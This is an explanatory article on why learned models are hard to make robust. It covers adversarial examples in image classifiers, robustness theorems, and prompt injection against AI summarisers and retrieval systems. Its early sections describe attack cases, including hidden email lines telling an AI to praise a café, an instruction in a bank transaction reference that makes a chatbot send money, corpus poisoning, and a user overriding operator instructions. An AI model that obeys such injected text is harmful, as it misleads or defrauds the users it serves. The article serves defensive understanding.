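# Why statistical learning systems are hard to make unhackable: adversarial inputs and prompt injection in AI summarisation and retrieval

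## How learned models read input, and what an attack on one is

Most software follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the examples. Neural networks, which are behind most current image recognition and all the well-known chatbots, contain millions or billions of these numbers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes these attacks as exploiting the "statistical, data-based nature" of the systems. These attacks add to the threats that all software faces.

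The field began with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate email. It now also covers large language models, which produce text and which companies have built into tools that summarise web pages, email and search results. Much of what those tools process comes from strangers, some of whom could gain from a wrong answer.

### Average inputs and worst inputs

Spam filtering shows how written rules differ from learned models. A written rule might send every message containing the word "prize" to the junk folder. Anyone who knows the rule can work out what it does to any message, and a spammer can get round it by misspelling the word. In the simplest learned filter, the fitting procedure gives every word a weight, and the filter adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose that "winner" and "prize" weigh 2 each, "agenda" and "minutes" weigh −1 each,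 other words weigh 0, and the filter rejects any message scoring 3 or more. A message containing "winner" and "prize" scores 4 and goes to the junk folder. If the spammer adds "agenda" and "minutes" at the bottom, the score falls to 2 and the filter lets the message through.

The weights correctly reflect that office words occur more often in honest mail. But that is a correlation in past data, and the sender chooses the words. Researchers use the term "non-robust feature" for a pattern that predicts well on ordinary data but flips under a small change to the input. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes spammers using both tricks: misspelling bad words and adding good ones. Around 2005, spammers moved their text into attached images, and once filters could extract that text, the spammers covered the images with random noise.

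So written rules don't guarantee security either. Learned models differ in that developers find out what they do mainly by testing, which means holding back some labelled examples and counting how many the model gets right. This measures average performance on typical data, whereas security depends on the worst input an attacker can find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The system would be extremely reliable for ordinary users, but an attacker who can search for a failing input may still succeed.

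The same contrast has a standard mathematical form. Write x for an ordinary input, y for its right answer, f for the model and L for a measure of how wrong an answer is. Ordinary testing estimates the average of L(f(x), y) over typical inputs. To measure robustness, testers let an attacker replace each x with any x′ within a distance ε, take the largest L(f(x′), y) that can result, and average those largest values. The change from x to x′ is called a perturbation. For images, a common limit is that no pixel may change by more than ε. A few hundred or a few thousand samples give a good estimate of the first average. The second requires searching for the worst x′ for every input, and Carlini and colleagues note that solving this problem exactly is usually intractable. Testers therefore use the best attack they have, so the robustness they measure is, if anything, too high.

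An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would see no relevant change. The usual illustration is a pair of panda pictures that look identical, only one of which the network labels "Panda"; *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared random and deliberately chosen changes to images of handwritten digits. The classifier still got 51% of the digits right when random noise made them hard for a person to read. It got none right after changes that the researchers had searched for, which were about a sixteenth the size of the noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, because they look convincing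 on natural data but are exposed as fakes on other inputs.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A claim that a model is robust is definite only if it comes with a threat model, which is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. In malware detection, for instance, the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as harmless (making a harmless program look malicious is of little use), and may rewrite the program freely as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could simply alter the model.

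An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from complete access, called the white-box setting, to black-box access, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and see the answers. Keeping the model secret gives only limited protection. Biggio and Roli describe how an attacker without access can collect similar data, train a substitute model, work out the attack on the substitute and then try it on the real target. Since the nineteenth century, security engineers have followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key.

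An adaptive attacker knows or probes a defence and revises the attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of it, and limited only by the threat model. This matters because people tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so a new defence may stop all of them and still fall to a slightly different one. According to *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), a test with a fixed attacker is relevant only to the extent that we expect that attacker to find the failures that exist.

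Defining an attack as a small change to an original input works awkwardly for text. The limit ε makes sense for a photograph that should still look the same after the change, but whoever writes a web page chooses every word on it, and there is no original page to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change threat model is highly limited even for images, but defend it as a useful exercise because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

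### From a web page to a summary

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next in the sequence. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

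A tool that summarises web pages wraps this process in a few steps:

1. The operator, meaning the company that offers the tool, writes standing instructions: three sentences, say, in a neutral tone.
2. A user opens a page and asks for a summary.
3. The tool fetches the page and extracts its text. Extraction can keep words that no visitor sees, such as white letters on a white background.
4. The tool joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the page's text into a single string, usually with markers between the parts, and converts it into one sequence of tokens.
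5. The model continues the sequence, and the tool displays the continuation as the summary.

Most of the trouble comes from joining the operator's instructions and other text into one input. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) found it somewhat surprising that developers built applications on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, by gluing strings together. The markers between the parts are themselves tokens. Developers can train a model to give the operator's part priority, but training produces only a tendency, learned from examples like everything else in the model. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that inside the model there is only a "next token", and argues that prompt injection may therefore never be completely prevented. *LLM01:2025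 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, points out that injected text need not be readable by people as long as the model parses it.

Many tools have to find the right document before they can summarise it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which answers from them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages. The first is the sources. In the second, the operator cuts them into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is similar for passages on similar subjects. In the third, the system computes an embedding for the user's question, picks the passages with the nearest embeddings and often re-sorts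 them with another model. It copies the best few into the prompt in the fourth stage, generates an answer in the fifth and delivers it to the user in the sixth.

From the fourth stage on, the process is the same as in the summariser. The search adds a second learned component, which measures how closely a passage's subject matches the question, not whether the passage is true. An attacker who can add documents to the collection must therefore write text that ranks high for the question and, once in the prompt, steers the answer as the attacker wants. This is called corpus poisoning. Xu and colleagues stress that the attacker need not touch the model or anything the user types.

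### Three ways to attack with one email

Take an assistant that summarises a user's mail, and a message announcing that the team lunch is on Thursday at noon.

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and gets the model to override the operator's instructions. For example, a user tells an assistant to ignore those instructions and answer in rhyme, and it does.

Now suppose that the user asks for an ordinary summary, but the sender has added a line to the message asking any AI system that processes it to end the summary with praise for a certain café. If the praise appears, the sender has carried out an indirect prompt injection, in which an instruction arrives inside content that the model was only meant to process. The user may never see the line. In *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, David C (2023) imagines an attacker hiding an instruction in the reference field of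 a bank transaction. When the account holder asks a chatbot about this month's spending, the chatbot sends money to the attacker.

In the last case, the sender writes, falsely, that the lunch has moved to Friday. The message contains no instruction. The assistant reports the new day, as it should, and the user turns up a day late. This is planted content, which means false or slanted statements placed where a system will pick them up and repeat them.

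The Friday message contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for them would find nothing, and a model that ignored every instruction in its data would still pass on the false date. To detect the lie, a system would need information about the world or about the message's provenance, meaning where it came from and so how far to trust it. A person reading the original could also be fooled, but they would see the sender's address and the tone of the message, and a summary can remove both. The distinction between the two attacks is also less sharp than this example makes it look. A sentence such as "the most important point of this message is the change of day" has the form of a statement, but it may affect a summariser much as an instruction would.

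### A short history

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than current neural networks. Biggio and Roli date the first ones to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, gave a more general method that follows the model's gradient, the direction in which a change to the input alters the output fastest. Also in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks for image recognition and introduced the term "adversarial examples". Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, the day after Riley Goodside posted an example in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a text and followed the instructions in it.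 Four days after naming it, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection, an older attack on databases, but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, then introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against real products. One was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could summarise the page open in the user's browser and responded to instructions on that page that the user could not see. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that in August 2026 practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's list for the third time running, despite relatively few recorded incidents.

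### Three meanings of "unhackable"

People who call a system unhackable, or deny that any system could be, may have quite different things in mind.

A system is unhackable in the strict sense if no input that the threat model allows makes it fail. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, and even a long list of failed attacks does not show that. The defender needs a mathematical proof or a check of every permitted input. For a summariser open to the whole web, the permitted inputs are all the texts that fit in its context window.

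A system is unhackable in the practical sense if nobody can find a successful attack with reasonable resources, even though one may exist. Encryption is secure in roughly this way, since an attacker could in principle guess the key. Evidence of this kind of security comes from trials with capable attackers. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds within a set number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is about 63%, and an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost no money.

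In the containment sense, an attack may succeed without doing serious harm. David C recommended this approach in 2023, advising organisations to design their systems so that they could accept the worst thing the application has permission to do. In an announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which supports the foundation's project, likewise says that the work is to contain "what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". An agent here is a language model with tools for tasks such as sending mail or making payments. Without its payment tool, the bank's chatbot cannot make a payment, whatever text it processes. Removing tools helps less with a summariser, because it can still mislead the person who reads its output, for example by saying that lunch is on Friday.

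## Experiments on image classifiers: why useful correlations can be exploited

The spammer in the earlier example got past the filter by adding two words that any reader could see. In the panda example, the change is invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel value by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and the network labelled the panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts that researchers' early guesses about such failures were mostly wrong. They expected an attack to work only on the model they had designed it for, and they blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Researchers still don't agree on an explanation, but experiments now support several candidates.

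### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a weighted sum of the inputs, like the spam filter's score. Suppose that an attacker may change every input by at most ε. The attacker raises the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The score then shifts by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

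which is ε·m·n for n inputs whose weights have average size m. The change to any single input stays at ε however many inputs there are, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. Under the usual logistic formula, that is enough to raise the probability of a class from about 5% to about 95%. If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller even though each input changes by the same amount.

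Deep networks are nonlinear, but developers build them largely from components that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the linear attack to work on them too. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes how the network's error responds to each input value and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the error. It needs only one gradient calculation. They tested it on handwritten digits with ε at a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits easy for people to read. A linear classifier's error rate at telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that recognised all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

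They also trained two versions of the same kind of network on digits with random noise added. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked digits, so training on noise had given them almost no protection. The arithmetic above predicts this, since random changes almost never line up with the weights.

Linearity can't be the whole explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that some adversarial examples work where the network is clearly not linear, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. The linearity argument also takes the network's weights as given. It shows that many small sensitivities can add up to a large one, but doesn't explain why training would make a network sensitive to thousands of faint patterns.

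### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas and colleagues answer that the faint patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) over ordinary data is positive, meaning that the feature tends to have the same sign as the right answer. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes every input by the permitted δ that makes y·f(x + δ) smallest. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Training for accuracy rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not it is robust.

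A made-up example with two measurements, A and B, shows how this can go wrong. A averages 1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, while B averages 0.1 and −0.1. Within each class, the two are independent and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for A and 0.05 for B. The sign of A gives the right class 84% of the time, and the sign of B 98% of the time, because B's average, though small, is two standard deviations from zero. The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its positive-class average divided by its variance, which is 1 for A and 40 for B. This rule is right 99% of the time.

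An attacker who can change each measurement by up to 0.2, twice B's average, can reverse B and reduce the rule's accuracy to about 8%. A rule that used A alone would still be right 79% of the time under this attack, but it would be less accurate on ordinary data. Ilyas and colleagues give another example, though, in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust.

Their general version has two bell-shaped clouds of points in any number of dimensions. They prove that the vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The limit on the attacker's changes treats all directions equally, but the most accurate classifier is most sensitive in the directions where the data vary least. For a given total variation, an attacker can do the least damage when the clouds are equally wide in all directions.

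### Training on altered images

The theory would be of limited interest if real photographs contained few such features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by building new training sets from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes.

To make a "robust" set, they started with a network that had been adversarially trained, meaning that it was trained on attacks generated against it as it learned. The network's second-to-last layer converts an image into a list of numbers, and the network's answer depends only on that list. For each training image (a frog, say), they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the network computed nearly the same list for it as for the frog. They labelled the result "frog". The random starting image has no connection with the label, so only the features that the robust network uses should be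 informative in the new set. As a control, they built a "non-robust" set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each set by the standard method, without attacks.

| Training images | Training method | Correct, no attack | Correct, attacks up to 0.25 | Correct, attacks up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
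| Robust set | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The attack limits are maximum Euclidean lengths for the change to an image, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by a little more than one brightness step. Against attacks of this size, replacing only the training images raised accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2%. The training method was the same, so a good part of the vulnerability must come from the data. However, the remaining gap to 82.5% is large.

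In their other experiment, they took an ordinary network and picked a random target class for each training image. They searched for a small change to the image that made the network classify it as the target, then labelled the altered image with that class. To a person, the resulting collection is full of mistakes, with dogs labelled as cats and ships labelled as frogs. They then trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The figure was 87.9% on a version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, restricted to nine broad groups of animals.

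The new network can learn to recognise cats from pictures of dogs and ships because the pictures labelled "cat" also contain faint patterns that made the old network classify them as cats. A dog picture with this label still shows the visible shape of a dog, but across the whole collection dog shapes occur about equally often with every label, so they don't help predict it. The faint patterns do correlate with the label, so the new network learns them. When it later processes an ordinary photograph of a cat, it finds the same patterns and classifies the photograph as a cat. If the patterns had been quirks of the old network, with no connection to real cats, the new network's score would have been close to 10%.

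One worry is that the small changes may also have added a trace of visible cat features. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found a small effect. They also ran a version of the experiment that guards against it. They used the next class on the list as the target for each class, instead of a random target, so all dogs received the same wrong label. Visible shapes then predict the label during training but give the wrong answer on the test, so a network that relied on them would get almost everything wrong. The new network got 43.7% right.

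They then repeated the shifted-label version with changes computed on an adversarially trained network. Small changes rarely alter such a network's answers, so it should put few non-robust features into the pictures. The new network got only 5.8% of the test images right and gave the shifted label on 65.5%. With no useful faint patterns to learn from, it had learned the visible shapes and the wrong names for them. This control is perhaps the best evidence that the faint patterns were responsible for the earlier scores.

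### Why an attack on one model works on another

In early tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, attacks computed on one digit-recognition network caused a 40.9% error rate in another that was trained differently. This effect is called transfer, and attacks that use a substitute model depend on it.

If non-robust features are real patterns in the data, we should expect adversarial changes to transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs will rely on many of the same patterns, even if their designs differ and the teams that trained them never share any code. A change that reverses those patterns for one network therefore also reverses them for the other.

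Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the shifted-label images, whose faint patterns came from a network called ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. They also measured how often attacks built against ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of each design. The designs that learned more from the altered images were also fooled more often. The theory predicts this correlation, but the result is based on only five designs, which differ in other ways that could affect both measurements.

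Buckner asks whether non-robust features are properties of the world. Some may be artefacts of the method, like a lens flare, which lets us predict where the sun was although nothing in the scene has that shape. The distinction matters less for security than for scientists who want to learn from such features, because an attacker can manipulate an artefact as easily as a real property.

### Some adversarial examples are just bugs

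Some adversarial examples do not work through features of the data, although the title of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that all of them do. Nakkiran (2019) constructed such examples in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. His method searches for a change that fools one network while a group of separately trained copies still gives the right answer, so the change exploits a peculiarity of one set of weights. When he used these examples to build a mislabelled training set, a new network trained on it did not learn to classify ordinary images.

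Ilyas and colleagues accept Nakkiran's result. They write that their findings allow for other causes, and that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless developers discourage their use. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, another comment in the same published discussion, raises the possibility that the new network in their experiment simply copies the old one, given enough images labelled with the old one's answers. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, which rules out copying of weights. Nakkiran's examples are further evidence against the copying explanation, because they also carry the old network's answers but a new network can't learn anything useful from them.

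In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how common the bugs are. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measured how far the attacker's change shifted the copies' average answer. They then divided this shift by the typical difference in the answer between ordinary images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the attack moved the copies' answer as far as swapping in a real picture of the other class would. A result near 0 means that the attack fooled only the attacked network.

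They ran this on CIFAR-10 and counted a successful attack as a probable bug if its value was below 0.1. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on an ordinary network were probable bugs. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. So the weakest attacks mostly exploit quirks of the individual network, and slightly stronger ones almost always work through features that other networks share. In an adversarially trained network, probable bugs made up 42.8% of successful attacks at 5/255 and 3.5% at 32/255.

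This measure treats transfer as the sign of a feature, so it can't be used to show that features cause transfer. Crawford and colleagues do have two checks that don't rely on it:

- They repeated the retraining experiments. Training sets built from ordinary attacks gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones; sets built from Nakkiran's kind of attack gave 11.3% and 7.8%, which is no better than guessing.
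- They applied small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the attacked images. Ordinary attacks survived this 95.1% of the time, whereas 85.7% of the bugs went back to the correct label.

They add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuum and that the measure may fail for network designs whose results vary a lot between training runs.

Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours networks whose error stays low when their weights change slightly. At 1/255 it cut the share of probable bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average size of the smallest change that altered the features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The method seems able to fix bugs while leaving the network just as dependent on non-robust features. To remove that dependence, a network has to stop using information that helps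 it on ordinary images.

Crawford and colleagues also examined why the network trained on the robust set did so much worse than the adversarially trained one. The gap was even wider in their replication, where the two networks got 2.0% and 61.6% correct under attacks of 8/255 per value. Most successful attacks at this strength worked through features, so bugs did not explain the gap. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the "robust" images still contain non-robust features, which ordinary training picks up again. If so, Ilyas and colleagues did not remove these features as fully as they intended, but this does not undermine the experiments with wrong labels.

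### Features that share neurons

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that a faint pattern can change a network's answer because of how the network stores features. A feature here is a direction in the network's internal activity, and its strength is how far the activity extends in that direction. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But most features are absent from most images, so a network can store many more than 20 by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Because of this overlap, each active feature also produces a weak false signal, called interference, in the features that overlap with it.

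Suppose that one feature overlaps with 50 others, by 0.1 each. In an ordinary image, three of the 50 are active at strength 1, which gives a false signal of 0.3. This does no harm, because the network has learned to ignore anything below 0.5. An attacker who raises all 50 by just 0.2 produces a false signal of 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, well above the threshold. As in the linearity argument, many small changes add up to a large one, but here the changes are to features inside the network, and the attacker can do the same at every layer.

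Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. These networks pack in more features when the features are rarer in the training data. They trained 30 networks with features present between 10% and 100% of the time. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. They also trained toy networks on attacks, which reduced the packing. The ordinary networks they compared had about twice as much interference as the robust ones. Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend they found.

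The evidence is weaker for real networks because nobody can control the amount of superposition in them or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild another network's activity from a small number of features at a time. On ResNet18, an image classifier, the autoencoders made smaller errors when the classifier was more robust, as expected if robust classifiers have less superposition. The autoencoders also found more active features in attacked images than in clean ones. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under a strong multi-step attack. It rose only from 126 to 128 under the one-step fast gradient sign method, which doesn't fit well with the idea that interference drives every attack. Gorton and Lewis say they can't tell from these results how much of the vulnerability of real networks is due to superposition.

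### Far too many images count as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate the dimension of the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% probability. To sample this set, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is 90% sure that the image shows, for example, a cat. They measure dimension with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their main directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and equals the number of input dimensions if the variation is the same in every direction.

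Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. For an ordinary network, the set of images sampled for a class had a dimension of about 3,060, while real photographs of the class had a dimension of about 10. On ImageNet, the dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, it was more than 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and almost the same for a string of random letters. Most of the sampled images look like noise to a person.

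Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a set fills so much of the space of possible images that every image lies close to it. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, the expected squared distance from a random image includes the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. With 3,072 inputs, the expected squared distance falls from about 500 for a set of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in every dimension. Among the 18 networks they compared, the more robust ones had sets of lower dimension, down to about 250, and random images lay further from those sets. For a few classes of the most robust networks, where the dimension was 140 or less, the sampled images began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

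The comparison of the 18 networks is only correlational, and the sampling method may produce some of the correlation. The search starts from noise, which varies equally in all directions, and stops once the network is confident. A tiny change is enough for a fragile network, so the sampled images are still nearly pure noise and their measured dimension is close to the maximum. The search has to change the image much more for a robust network, so a low measured dimension could be a consequence of robustness rather than its cause. The human side of the comparison also consists only of photographs from a dataset, although people would recognise a cat in a line drawing or a grainy print too.

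### How far the explanations agree

Most of these explanations can be true together. Non-robust features explain why networks are sensitive to faint patterns and why different networks share that sensitivity. The linearity argument explains why many faint changes can add up to a large one, and superposition may be how this happens inside the network. Gorton and Lewis explain the experiment with wrong labels in a similar way. They suggest that attacks activate interfering combinations of parts that are useful on ordinary images. The explanation based on a set of images with a very high dimension could describe the same behaviour from outside the network. Nakkiran's bugs are also compatible with the rest, as long as nobody claims that features explain everything.

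Researchers disagree about which explanation is fundamental. Salvatore and colleagues think that non-robust features alone cannot explain why the whole set shrinks in robust networks, and they regard relying on such features as giving up on making machine vision work like human vision. Older theories attributed the vulnerability to the high dimension of images. Ilyas and colleagues reply that developers can train reasonably robust classifiers on the same images, so the number of pixels alone cannot explain it. This objection does not apply to Salvatore and colleagues, because the dimension they measure depends on the network and can fall with training.

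The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the supposed cause and observed the effect. Ilyas and colleagues did this with the training images of real networks, and Crawford and colleagues obtained similar results. Gorton and Lewis did it only in toy networks. In ResNet18, they compared classifiers with different amounts of adversarial training, which shows at most that robustness affects superposition. A developer who wants a robust classifier can rely on the finding about features, which implies that collecting more of the same data and fitting it better will not remove the problem.

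Automated search has found comparable weaknesses in language models, including sequences of tokens that look like gibberish to a person but work as attacks.

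## Theorems and scaling studies on robust classifiers

Ordinary training makes a network depend on non-robust features because they help it on ordinary images. A developer who needs robustness could try another training method. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) listed four possible reasons why nobody had yet trained a robust classifier: none exists, finding one takes too much data, the data would suffice but the computation would take too long, or researchers haven't found the right algorithm. Theorists have proved that each of the first three can occur, but only for artificial data that they defined. A proof can cover classifiers that nobody has built, which an experiment can't, but whether it applies to photographs depends on how well they fit its assumptions.

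### A price in accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) defines a task with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and it gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the weak features of a positive example so that they centre on −0.03, as in the negative class. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 makes little difference to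 it.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, whenever ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p / (1 − p).

If the reliable feature is right 95% of the time, p / (1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

Counting gives the same number. Suppose an example's reliable feature is +1 and its weak features centre on −0.03. It could be a positive example after an attack, or an ordinary negative example whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier can't distinguish the two, so whenever it gets the attacked example right, it gets the ordinary one wrong. Ordinary examples with a wrong reliable feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier that is 99% accurate is wrong on 1% of the data, so it can misclassify at most a fifth of these. It can therefore be right on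 at most a fifth of the attacked examples whose reliable feature is correct, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. In the other attacked examples, every feature points to the wrong class, and using the permitted errors to get those right would add even less to accuracy under attack.

With 96% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. With 95% standard accuracy, the limit is 95%, and a classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches it. More data would not remove this trade-off between standard and robust accuracy, because it comes from the data distribution. The trade-off disappears if the reliable feature is always right, so the theorem applies to photographs only if robust features alone cannot determine the class of some images.

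Experiments on real images are at least consistent with this. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when they had few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits. As they added images, the benefit shrank, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy.

### Errors that are never far away

Several other theorems use isoperimetric inequalities, which identify the shape of a given size that grows least when we add every point within a distance ε of it. In the plane, that shape is a disc. For points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, it is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary), as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains. In high dimensions, even the slowest-growing shape soon covers nearly everything as ε increases. If the shape is the set of inputs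 that a classifier gets wrong, nearly every input is therefore close to an error.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lies on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. They then searched for errors along the sphere itself, so that every altered point still had an unambiguous right answer. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

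Their theorem limits how far a typical point can be from the nearest error. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size, so most points lie near the equator, whichever pole we choose. The errors are farthest from everything else when they form a cap around one pole. But even a cap that holds 1% of the sphere reaches down to about 2.33/√n above the equator, which is 0.10 for n = 500. Most points are therefore about 0.1 from an error. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million only raises this distance to about 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three designs, and in all of them the distance was close to the largest the theorem allows.

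The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and such a classifier is easy to write for this task because it only has to compare the length of the input with a threshold such as 1.15. Bubeck and colleagues make this point to argue against treating the spheres as evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a general method that also solves the task almost perfectly, from a modest amount of data. Gilmer and colleagues themselves doubted that digit classifiers are near such a limit. For MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they constructed a set that contains 1% of the images but whose average distance from an image is 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away. So digit classifiers could be made much more robust without becoming more accurate.

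Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a bound that covers every classifier, including a perfect one. Images are points in a cube, with each of n pixel values between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest probability density of real images in that class, where 1 means that the images are spread evenly over the cube. A random image of the class is then either misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of a misclassified point, with a probability of at least

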